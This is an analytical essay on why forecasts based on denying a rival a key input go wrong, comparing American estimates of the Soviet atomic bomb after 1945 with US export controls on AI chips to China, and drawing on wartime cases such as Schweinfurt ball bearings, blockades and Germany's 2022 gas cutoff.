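# Overconfidence from Denying Rivals Key Inputs: Uranium after 1945 and AI Chips since 2022

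## What uranium does in a bomb and what chips do in AI

A denial estimate forecasts how long a rival will lag behind, based mainly on the rival's lack of one input. The argument is that the rival lacks X and X is necessary, so the rival is N years away. American analysts applied this argument to the Soviet Union and uranium after 1945. A similar argument has accompanied American export controls since 2022, when the United States applied them to advanced computer chips. These controls require a government licence to sell listed goods to listed buyers or countries. In this case the rival is China, and X is the chips that train and run AI models, together with the machines that make them.

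The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had circulated for the last time its estimate that the most probable date was mid-1953. Steury also explains that uranium drew so much of the analysts' attention because it seemed measurable. Soviet secrecy hid the laboratories, but geologists had surveyed the ground before the war. Chips have some of the same appeal because they come from a small number of factories and an outsider can try to count them.

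To turn a count into a number of years, however, an analyst also has to know where in the process the input enters and how much of it the process needs.

### From ore to plutonium

Uranium is mined as ore, and an ore's grade is the share of uranium in it. By the definition Steury gives, high-grade ore contains 50 percent uranium or more, whereas the Soviet Union often had to work with 1 or 2 percent. Even lower grades are usable. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), most of the uranium from the Soviet Union's Eastern European satellites was in ores of roughly 0.03 to 0.3 percent uranium oxide, which only a vast amount of hand sorting could have made productive. Leaving losses aside, a tonne of uranium takes 2 tonnes of ore at 50 percent uranium, 100 tonnes at 1 percent, and nearly 1,200 tonnes at 0.1 percent oxide. Poor ore therefore takes more labour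 and time to process, but the uranium it yields is no different.

Chemical plants turn the ore into uranium oxide, purify the oxide and reduce it to metal. These middle steps can delay a project that has plenty of ore. The physicist Henry Smyth describes one such delay in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of its bomb project. At the end of 1941 the world's stock of uranium metal was a few grams of good metal and a few pounds of impure powder. There was still almost none for most of 1942, which seriously delayed the work, although a survey that November found that suppliers could deliver enough ore immediately.

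Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes two ways to get from this mixture to a bomb. One is to separate out the uranium-235. This took only about 10 tonnes of natural uranium per American bomb, but the isotopes are chemically identical, and separating them used about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. The other is to convert uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that ordinary chemistry can extract. The first Soviet bomb and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki both used plutonium.

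A reactor converts uranium into plutonium. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei if something slows them down first. The slowing material, or moderator, can be graphite or heavy water, which is water containing a heavier form of hydrogen. The American project chose graphite because it could not expect to get large amounts of heavy water for months or years. Other neutrons enter nuclei of uranium-238, which become uranium-239 and then decay into neptunium and finally plutonium-239.

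The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* describes how the Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium from uranium. Workers formed uranium into rods 22 centimetres long, sealed them in aluminium and loaded more than 60,000 of the sealed rods, called slugs, into a block of graphite. Every four to six weeks they pushed out 10 to 20 percent of the slugs, which then cooled under water for two to three months. More than a dozen chemical steps separated the plutonium from everything else, and scientists at Los Alamos used it to build the bomb.

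These steps take time even when a country already has the uranium. According to Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian nuclear weapons institute at Sarov, the Soviet production reactor started in June 1948, the separation plant opened that December, and the finished plutonium hemispheres followed in August 1949. The test came fourteen months after the reactor started.

### Why kilograms of plutonium take tonnes of uranium

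The plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb weighed 6.2 kilograms and measured about 9 centimetres across, according to the photograph caption *Harold Agnew with the Plutonium Core*. A reactor that makes the plutonium for such a core needs thousands of times that weight in uranium, mainly because a chain reaction dies out so easily.

Physicists describe the reaction by a multiplication factor, k: the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, in an imaginary pile (the early word for a reactor) of infinite size. A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface. If L is the share that escapes, the reaction sustains itself only when

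k × (1 − L) ≥ 1, or equivalently L ≤ 1 − 1/k.

Smyth's figures show how thin the margin was. Commercial uranium oxide with 2 to 5 percent impurities gave a k of about 0.87, so no pile made of it would have run, however large. Oxide with less than 1 percent impurities gave 0.98, which is still too low. In July 1942 a test with more highly purified oxide gave 1.007. By the formula above, a pile of that quality could lose only 0.7 percent of its neutrons and still run. Even at 1.05, the best that the physicist Arthur Compton then expected from highly purified oxide and graphite, it could lose just under 5 percent. Neutrons arise throughout the volume of a pile but escape through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface, so a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them.

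This is why the first reactors needed tons of uranium. Vasily Emelyanov, who worked on the Soviet project, wrote in a 1962 bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that, according to calculations, a reactor would need 25 to 50 tons of uranium metal and several hundred tons of graphite. The first Soviet reactor, F-1, which started in December 1946, contained 34.8 tonnes of metal, 12.9 tonnes of uranium dioxide and 420 tonnes of graphite, by Chernyshev's account. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago, the world's first, had started four years earlier with about 6 tonnes of metal and 40 tonnes of oxide.

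Smyth gives two reasons why such a pile cannot serve as a bomb. Slowed neutrons act too slowly to produce more than a feeble explosion, and a pile is far too big to carry. A few kilograms of plutonium will explode without a moderator to slow the neutrons, because plutonium contains no uranium-238 to absorb them.

A pile that only sustains a reaction does not produce plutonium in useful amounts. Each fission releases a fixed amount of energy and at most a few spare neutrons that can make plutonium, so plutonium output rises in proportion to power. Smyth estimated that producing a kilogram a day would require 500,000 to 1,500,000 kilowatts, and compared this with the Grand Coulee Dam's planned capacity of 2,000,000 kilowatts. Fermi's reactor ran at 200 watts at most and would have needed at least 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, a figure consistent with a bomb containing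 about ten kilograms. The Soviet production reactor was therefore much larger than F-1, with 150 tonnes of uranium, more than 1,000 tonnes of graphite and a design power of 100,000 kilowatts.

Only a small fraction of the uranium turns into plutonium before workers remove it from the reactor. The National Park Service puts the ratio of uranium to plutonium at about 4,000 to 1, and its *Producing Plutonium* gives a similar yield for the Hanford separation plant, about 250 grams from each ton of irradiated uranium. At 4,000 to 1, the Nagasaki core corresponds to about 25 tonnes of uranium. A plutonium programme needs a large load of uranium to start its first reactor, and then a continuing supply roughly in proportion to the number of bombs it builds.

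### From a chip design to a data centre

The supply chain for an AI chip has more specialised stages, run by different companies, often in different countries. First, a company such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China designs the chip, deciding how many arithmetic units it will have and how data will reach them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then fabricates the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei increasingly on SMIC in China.

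Foundries depend in turn on lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on each square millimetre. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines. A foundry with older machines can still make finer patterns by exposing a layer several times, but this lowers throughput and raises cost and the risk of errors, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

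Chipmakers can also add computing power by making the die larger, up to a limit of about 850 square millimetres, but a greater share of larger dies will be defective and wasted. If defects are spread evenly across the silicon, the share of dies that work falls exponentially with area. For example, if 70 percent of small dies work, only 49 percent of dies twice the size will.

A fast logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Manufacturers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic die. The two exchange data through thousands of tiny wires in an interposer, a slice of silicon underneath both. Assembling these pieces is called packaging, and it has become a demanding stage of production. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. A failed assembly can waste good logic dies and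 good memory.

A chokepoint is a stage or material that others need and few suppliers control. The chip supply chain has several, and a company can control one while depending on foreign suppliers for the next. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

Finished chips go into data centres, where power, cooling and fast networks let thousands of them work as one machine. The network matters because chips sit idle while they wait for data from other chips, so the usable compute (processing capacity for AI) is always less than the chips' combined capacity. A data centre's location doesn't show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about three-quarters of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China, but cautions that customers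 elsewhere can reach many of these systems through cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise counts the compute that AI developers use separately from the compute they own.

### Training a model and running it

Developers use chips mainly to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data or score well on set tasks. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Running a model, or inference, means applying the finished weights to a user's request. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, but the total computation grows with the number of users and tasks.

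Running a model involves two stages that make different demands on a chip. In the prefill stage, the model processes the request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the decode stage, it produces the answer piece by piece, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each piece. Decoding therefore depends more on how fast the memory delivers data than on how fast the chip calculates, so a shortage of HBM hurts decoding most. Training and running a model also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, much of the computing goes to running the model. Developers also need chips for the experiments that precede a large training run.

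Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. They divide a chip's processing power by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed at 8-bit precision, so on that measure a thousand of them equal about 500 H100e.

The unit is convenient but crude because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it leaves out memory, networking and software. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, so it may do better than half an H100 in decoding, though Huawei's less mature software tends to reduce its performance. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index, by Jason Li, that compares chips for inference by their raw speed, their memory and the links between them.

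### Preventing, delaying and limiting quantity

A government may withhold an input to prevent a rival from ever obtaining a capability, to delay the rival in obtaining it, or to limit how much of it the rival can have. With uranium, prevention means keeping the rival from ever collecting enough to load its first reactor, and delay means making that amount take longer to collect. Limiting quantity means restricting the ore the rival gets after that, and therefore the number of bombs it can build.

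One of these aims can be achieved without the others. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave separate forecasts for the date of the first bomb and for the largest stockpile the Soviet Union could have in 1955. A country may start its first reactor on schedule and still lack the uranium for a second. Similarly, an AI company may get enough chips to train a strong model but too few to serve its customers or run many experiments at once.

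They also require different evidence. A single successful test refutes a claim of prevention. Limits on quantity can be measured by counting bombs or H100e. Delay is harder to establish because it is the difference between the date the rival succeeded and the date it would have succeeded with free access to the input, which nobody can observe.

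## How a shortage is turned into a number of years, and where the arithmetic fails

An analyst can still calculate a delay in advance from three quantities: the amount of the input that the rival's project requires (R), the stock the rival already holds (S), and the amount it can obtain each year (F). The number of years it needs to collect the rest is

T = (R − S) / F.

In a hypothetical example, a rival needs 150 tonnes of uranium to load its first reactor, has none, and can mine 30 tonnes a year. An analyst forecasts that getting the uranium will take five years, then finds three mistakes one after another.

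| What the analyst learns | R (tonnes) | S (tonnes) | F (tonnes a year) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 150 | 0 | 30 | 5 years |
| The rival has a hidden stock | 150 | 60 | 30 | 3 years |
| Its mines also yield twice as much | 150 | 60 | 60 | 1.5 years |
| Its reactor also needs less uranium | 100 | 60 | 60 | 8 months |

Each of these corrections alone would still leave a forecast of at least two and a half years. Together they reduce it to eight months, because each correction applies to what remains after the others. Cutting the requirement by 50 tonnes removes a third of the original 150-tonne shortfall, but more than half of the 90 tonnes that remain once the analyst accounts for the stock.

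Smaller errors compound too. If the requirement is 20 percent lower than the analyst thought, the flow is 20 percent higher, and the hidden stock equals 20 percent of the estimated requirement, a forecast of five years should have been two and a half.

The errors in a denial estimate tend to have common causes, so they are less likely to cancel out. Analysts who count only the mines and stocks they know about will set both S and F too low. If they take R from their own country's first attempt, they may set it too high, since a second builder can learn from the first, although an inexperienced one can also waste more. The flow also rarely stays constant when a government is trying to raise it. A rival that mines 30 tonnes in the first year, 60 in the second and 90 in the third reaches 150 tonnes after two years and eight months.

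T also covers only one input. Suppose the reactor takes three years to build, and the rival builds it while mining uranium. A five-year uranium shortage then delays the reactor by two years, and a three-year shortage doesn't delay it at all.

### When other inputs can stand in

The requirement R is a single number only if nothing can replace the input. The wartime American project had two values of R for a bomb, because separating uranium-235 took less than half as much natural uranium as making plutonium. Separation, however, used most of the project's budget.

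Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and an input becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to the others, producers use about 5 percent less of it relative to the others. If σ is zero, they use inputs in the same proportions whatever the price.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, apply this idea to Germany's loss of Russian gas, using a standard formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Rescaled so that output before the cut equals 1, it is

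y = [a × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here g is the fraction of the input that remains, a is the input's share of total costs before the cut, and y is the fraction of output that remains if the supply of everything else stays the same. For example, take an input with a 5 percent share, halve it, and set the elasticity at 0.5. Both exponents are then −1, so y = 1 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) = 1 / 1.05, or about 0.95. Output falls by about 5 percent. (At elasticities of exactly 0 and 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, and its limits apply instead: y = g and y = g^a.)

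| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when a 5 percent input halves | Output lost when a 50 percent input halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | about 30 percent | about 46 percent |
| 0.5 | about 5 percent | about 33 percent |
| 1 | about 3.4 percent | about 29 percent |

Most of the benefit of substitution in the middle column comes between elasticities of 0 and 0.5, so an analyst who rounds a low elasticity down to zero makes a large mistake. But cutting the supply of an input that accounts for half of all costs still does serious harm to the producer, even at an elasticity of 1. The loss also depends on the size of the cut. At an elasticity of 0.5, removing 90 percent of an input that accounts for 5 percent of costs reduces output by 31 percent, and removing all of it stops production at any elasticity up to 1.

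The table holds the other inputs constant, but a determined government can add more of them. At an elasticity of 0.5, about 5.6 percent more of everything else makes up for halving the 5 percent input. A company will pay for this only while the product is worth the expense. A government that wants a bomb whatever the expense can process low-grade uranium ore that no commercial mine would touch, or take labour and materials from civilians. Estimates based on how firms behave in a market leave these options out. At an elasticity of 0.1, however, even unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output only from 69.5 to 69.7 percent of its former level.

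Elasticities also grow with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight but may be able to with time, and Moll and colleagues record a German case in which this happened. They add that a whole economy substitutes more easily than a single plant. A factory that makes ammonia from gas may have no alternative to gas, but its customers can import ammonia. They suggest that industrialists so often believe substitution is impossible because they are judging from their own machines, for which they may be right.

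### Ball bearings

In 1943 American planners made a stock-and-flow calculation about Germany in which the stock was running down instead of building up. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply of ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines and vehicles turn with little friction.

The economist Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, describes the Economic Objectives Unit, a group of civilian analysts in London who advised the American air forces. In April 1943 they estimated how long it would take to halve Germany's first-line fighter strength if bearing production stopped. They put that strength at 2,000 aircraft, of which Germany lost and replaced about 650 a month. Without replacements, half the force would be gone in a month and a half. But bearings already in stock or on their way through the factories would keep replacements coming for several months,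 so the analysts estimated a full five months. For tanks, which Germany lost at 1,000 a month out of 10,000, they estimated nine months. Existing stocks account for roughly three and a half to four months of each estimate.

American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), which drew on captured records and interrogations, the town's bearing production in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers and did not attack the town again for four months.

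The German government used the interval to appoint an official with unlimited priority for requisitioning men and materials, and to begin moving production to scattered sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on their stocks. The machines in the plants had also survived much better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

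The economist Mancur Olson drew a general argument from this episode in 1962. As a VoxEU column on his work explains, German industry had been using many of its ball bearings where plain bearings would have done, so it could switch those uses to plain bearings and keep the ball bearings for where they were needed. Olson criticised methods of choosing targets that assumed fixed proportions between inputs and output. Because that assumption ruled out substitution from the start, it implied that losing any one "essential" commodity would cripple an economy.

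The planners seem less naive than this in Rostow's account. They expected Germany to protect its fighter production from a bearing shortage, and hoped the shortage would affect its other armaments. They also believed that bombers should attack a chosen industry persistently to keep it crippled, but the losses over Schweinfurt prevented such persistent attacks.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, thought the attack failed because the Allies interrupted it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010), he recalled that stocks covered only six to eight weeks and that factories sent men with knapsacks to collect each day's bearings. In his view, the Allies had thrown away a success. The German recovery shows only that industry could survive an interrupted attack, so neither it nor Speer's recollections can establish what further raids would have done.

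### Food and gas

Olson extended the argument to food in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a study of how Britain got through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. He argued that whether something is a necessity depends on how people use it rather than on the type of good. People in a rich country eat a lot of food that they don't need for survival, and they can give that up first.

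In the First World War, the German navy calculated that its submarines could sink up to 600,000 tons of cargo a month and that this would starve Britain out of the war within six months. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) shows that sinkings passed 850,000 tons in April 1917, but Britain did not starve. This was partly because monthly sinkings fell below 300,000 tons by September, once merchant ships sailed in escorted convoys. Britain also adapted. It bought more from North America, so each ship made shorter voyages and could carry more in a year, and it cut imports by about 583,000 tons a month between 1916 and 1917. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which yield more calories per acre than livestock. Average consumption stayed above 3,300 calories a day, the standard requirement for a working man.

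Before the war Britain grew only 35 percent of its calories and Germany grew 80 percent, but it was Germany that went hungry. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the Allied blockade, and most of the rest to a mobilisation that damaged German farming. The share of an input that a country imports is therefore a poor guide to how much a cutoff will hurt it.

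The German gas crisis of 2022 is a cleaner test, because economists published conflicting forecasts before Russia cut off the supply. At the time, Germany imported about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. In March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues predicted in *What if?* (2022) that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a gas cutoff could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War.

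Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the elasticity of substitution that forecasters assumed. If gas is 1 percent of total expenditure, the CES formula implies that a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent at an elasticity of 0, by 2.7 percent at 0.05 and by 0.2 percent at 1. The forecasters also disagreed about replacement supplies. *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, one of the more pessimistic studies, put the loss at 3.2 to 8 percent in its main scenario, but at only 1.2 to 3 percent if Germany could easily buy gas elsewhere. In either case, weaker demand would add a further 2 to 4 percent.

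Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. According to Moll and colleagues, the Russian gas lost from July 2022 to March 2023 equalled 41 percent of Germany's previous consumption. Extra imports from other countries made up 33 percentage points of this, and Germany cut its gas use by 20 percent, which left a surplus for storage. Industry used 26 percent less gas and households 17 percent less. The economy still grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

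These growth figures rule out the highest forecasts, since a loss of 12 percent would mean that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent. They don't give the exact loss, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Germany also had more time to adapt than some critics of an early embargo had assumed. Bachmann and colleagues had advised that any embargo should begin quickly, so that firms could use the summer to adjust. Moll and colleagues later calculated that even if supplies had stopped at the end of March 2022, Germany would have finished the following winter with its gas storage about 25 percent full.

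This evidence applies only partly to a government trying to stop one project. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and metals fell by close to 20 percent, while the rest of industry hardly declined. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, remarks that the shock may have been major for BASF but was not for the economy as a whole. A bomb programme depends on uranium much as a chemical plant depends on gas, so a small national loss is weak evidence of how the programme would fare. But a government can give such a programme first claim on whatever remains, as Germany did for its bearing plants. Hassan also points out that forecasts of this kind assume that prices still give people a reason to economise. A planned economy may lack that incentive and substitute wastefully, even while it directs all its resources to one goal.

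### When no substitute arrives in time

The bombing of Germany also provides the best evidence for denial. In May 1944 the Allies began attacking the plants that made synthetic oil, which were Germany's only source of aviation fuel. The plants were too large and complex for German engineers to disperse easily. Another official received overriding priority and as many as 350,000 workers for repairs and new construction. His crews often had plants partly running again within days or weeks, but this time the Allies kept returning to bomb them.

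The Leuna plant, the largest, was attacked 22 times and averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Monthly output from all the synthetic plants fell from 310,000 tons before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel fell even more steeply, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The armed forces nearly exhausted their reserves in six months. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet advance at the Vistula, but the tanks had no fuel and were overrun.

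The same raids reduced the supply of nitrogen, which Germany needed for fertiliser and explosives. Monthly production fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. At first the government protected munitions production by diverting nitrogen from farmers, who had been receiving 54 percent of the total. This is the kind of substitution Olson described, and it worked until farmers had little nitrogen left to divert. After that the supply of explosives fell, and munitions factories began to fill shells partly with rock salt.

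Japan's experience was similar. According to Harrison's *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (2020), American submarines had cut off most of Japan's trade with its occupied territories by 1944, and American investigators judged that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945. Even so, Harrison argues that economic warfare in the two world wars worked alongside fighting and did not replace it. Combat used up the enemy's weapons and fuel, while blockade or bombing limited how much the enemy could replace. A country denied uranium or chips in peacetime can wait, because it isn't losing its existing stock in battle.

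Olson accepted that substitution has limits, and thought it worked best in a rich economy that had lost only part of its supply and had many inessential uses to give up. Where the remaining supply is small and every use is essential, the result depends on how quickly the rival can build a replacement. Replacing high-bandwidth memory requires new factories as well as new designs. Germany had so little oil of its own that it spent years before the war building synthetic oil plants as a substitute, and in 1944 it had only months to replace those plants.

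## American estimates of the Soviet bomb and the evidence they set aside

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up and control uranium and thorium, another metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust. On 3 December 1945 he reported on the world's supply of both metals in a secret letter, which the State Department later published. His first conclusion was that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output "from presently producing countries".

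This figure covers only what working mines were producing in 1945, so it leaves out countries that had uranium but no mines. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin describes the 97 percent as a share of the world's known uranium, but Groves gave much lower shares for deposits that nobody was mining yet. He estimated that the British Empire had 60 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be worked commercially, in South Africa, and that Sweden had the other 40 percent. Of the low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more, regardless of cost, he estimated that the Trust's group had 35 percent, while Russia and Argentina had 65 percent.

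Groves thought that only Russia, and possibly Sweden, might challenge the Trust's position in the near future. But he judged Russia's resources far inferior, and thought the Russians in all probability could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

In that clause Groves named the condition under which his forecast would fail, but he wrongly treated it as improbable. Stalin's government met the condition, though a mining company would not have. Gordin describes how Stalin could direct the whole economy towards the bomb, at the expense of an impoverished population, while searching Central Asia for uranium. According to a State Department note of July 1949, American analysts believed that mines inside the Soviet Union were yielding 100 to 150 tons of uranium oxide a year and that another 470 to 700 tons a year came from abroad, mostly from Saxony in eastern Germany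 and from Czechoslovakia. More than four-fifths of the estimated supply therefore came from countries that Groves's letter does not mention.

Groves's estimate of how much uranium a bomb project needs was more accurate. He assumed a minimum working stock of 100 tons of uranium and thorium. That was about right, since the first Soviet reactor held roughly 46 tonnes and the production reactor held 150. He also warned that all his numbers were rough and that the Trust could never control the world's entire supply.

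### From a range of years to a single date

Groves made three forecasts in the autumn of 1945, which Gordin has collected. In September he told the War Department that the Russians would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its efforts were. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet project run in complete secrecy would probably take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

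Physicists who had worked on the bomb tended to give shorter estimates. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered each country's incentives, scientists, technology and access to uranium, and estimated five years. Gordin observes that the people with the most access to secrets generally forecast the longest delays. Unlike most of the physicists, Groves knew how much of the uranium trade the Trust controlled.

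The official estimates began in October 1946 with a paragraph in a paper called ORE 3/1, which surveyed several Soviet weapons programmes.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 1950 to 1965 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
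| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | about 1951 |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE 3/1 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | American atomic intelligence analysts | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA, to President Truman | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | the same, but mid-1951 at the earliest if the Soviet Union used only heavy water |
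| 24 August 1949 | ORE | the same as in July 1948 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, only four months before the window in ORE 3/1 opened. By July 1948 the analysts had narrowed that window to one most probable date, which was three years and ten months too late. Steury remarks that further analysis made the projections more precise and less accurate. This is true of the most probable date, but the earliest possible date moved from January 1950 to 1951 during 1947, then back to mid-1950.

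Little evidence supported the extra precision. ORE 3/1 had called any such estimate educated guesswork at best, and in December 1947 ORE wrote that a probable date could not be estimated. Seven months later the CIA gave Truman a probable date, in a memorandum that also told him nothing received since December required a change in the argument. The one new fact it reported about the pace of the work was that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That could equally be a reason to expect a late bomb or to expect the project to get more men and money.

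Burr (2009) found in the declassified papers that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, ORE was still estimating that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date the analysts had thought possible. The committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 estimate, and one senator called it a very bad mistake. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written a week after the hearing, also compared the explosion with the mid-1950 date.

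### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin with news that a plant once owned by the chemical company I. G. Farben at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just started making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the American analysts on the case, writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the engineer thought the calcium was for slowing neutrons, but the analysts thought it was more likely for making uranium metal. The German company Auergesellschaft had used calcium that way during the war, and its specialist Nikolaus Riehl was now working for the Soviet Union with his whole team.

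By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report. The Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to make it purer.

Calcium makes uranium metal by taking the fluorine out of uranium fluoride:

UF₄ + 2 Ca → U + 2 CaF₂

Producing each atom of uranium metal requires two atoms of calcium, and the ratio is the same if the plant starts from uranium dioxide. A uranium atom has a mass of about 238 units and two calcium atoms about 80, so 30 tons of calcium can yield at most 30 × 238/80, or about 89 tons of uranium. A real plant gets less because it adds surplus calcium to complete the reaction and loses some material. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* puts the practical figure at 60 tons of uranium a month, about two-thirds of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, it would take two and a half months to make the metal for the Soviet production reactor.

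The analysts looked for innocent explanations. American firms made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year for purposes other than atomic energy. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month to remove traces of gas from radio tubes, and 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, but neither product was distilled. Purity mattered in a reactor because even tiny amounts of boron or certain other elements would absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. The American metallurgist Frank Spedding analysed samples from Bitterfeld in late 1947 and found that the distilled calcium met American atomic standards.

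An informant with access to the company's records then supplied proof that three railway cars of the calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Riehl's team worked there, and British intelligence already knew that uranium ore from Czechoslovakia was going there too.

The dispute was over how large a programme all this implied. In their report of 1 June 1947, the American analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They were presumably thinking of the Hanford reactors, which ran at about 250 megawatts each. But they rejected the inference because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". They estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They concluded that the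 programme was going badly and had too little uranium metal to run anything bigger than a very small pilot reactor.

Their own numbers don't justify this conclusion. If the 514 tons was the usual oxide, U₃O₈, it contained about 436 tons of uranium. By the American estimates of 1948 and 1949, two Hanford-type reactors would need about 200 tons to load and 500 tons a year to run. Ignoring processing losses, the ore in the June 1947 report would have started both reactors and kept them running for nearly five years. That may be too little for a long-term programme, but it is far more than a first bomb requires.

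The analysts also passed over an intermediate possibility, a single reactor of moderate size. The Soviet Union was building one, and by Smyth's figures it could produce enough plutonium for the core of a Nagasaki-type bomb in one to three months at its full power of 100 megawatts.

In mid-1949 the evidence from calcium and from ore still conflicted. The analysts put the stock of distilled calcium at 680 tons, easily enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but their ore estimate allowed for probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. They resolved the conflict by assuming that the Soviets had either one 250-megawatt graphite reactor or one heavy-water reactor.

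In retrospect Lowenhaupt called the original rejection hubris, because nobody had considered that the ore estimate might be too low. The analysts did have some reason for caution about the calcium. Soviet managers had ordered thirty tons a month, but Bitterfeld ran short of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel while trying to produce it. Even a full delivery would not prove that the Soviet Union had enough ore to go with it. But the calcium evidence was recent, came from several sources and included the factory's own records, whereas the ore estimate rested on prewar geological surveys of a country that was now looking for uranium. The calcium evidence should at least have led the analysts to widen their range for ore.

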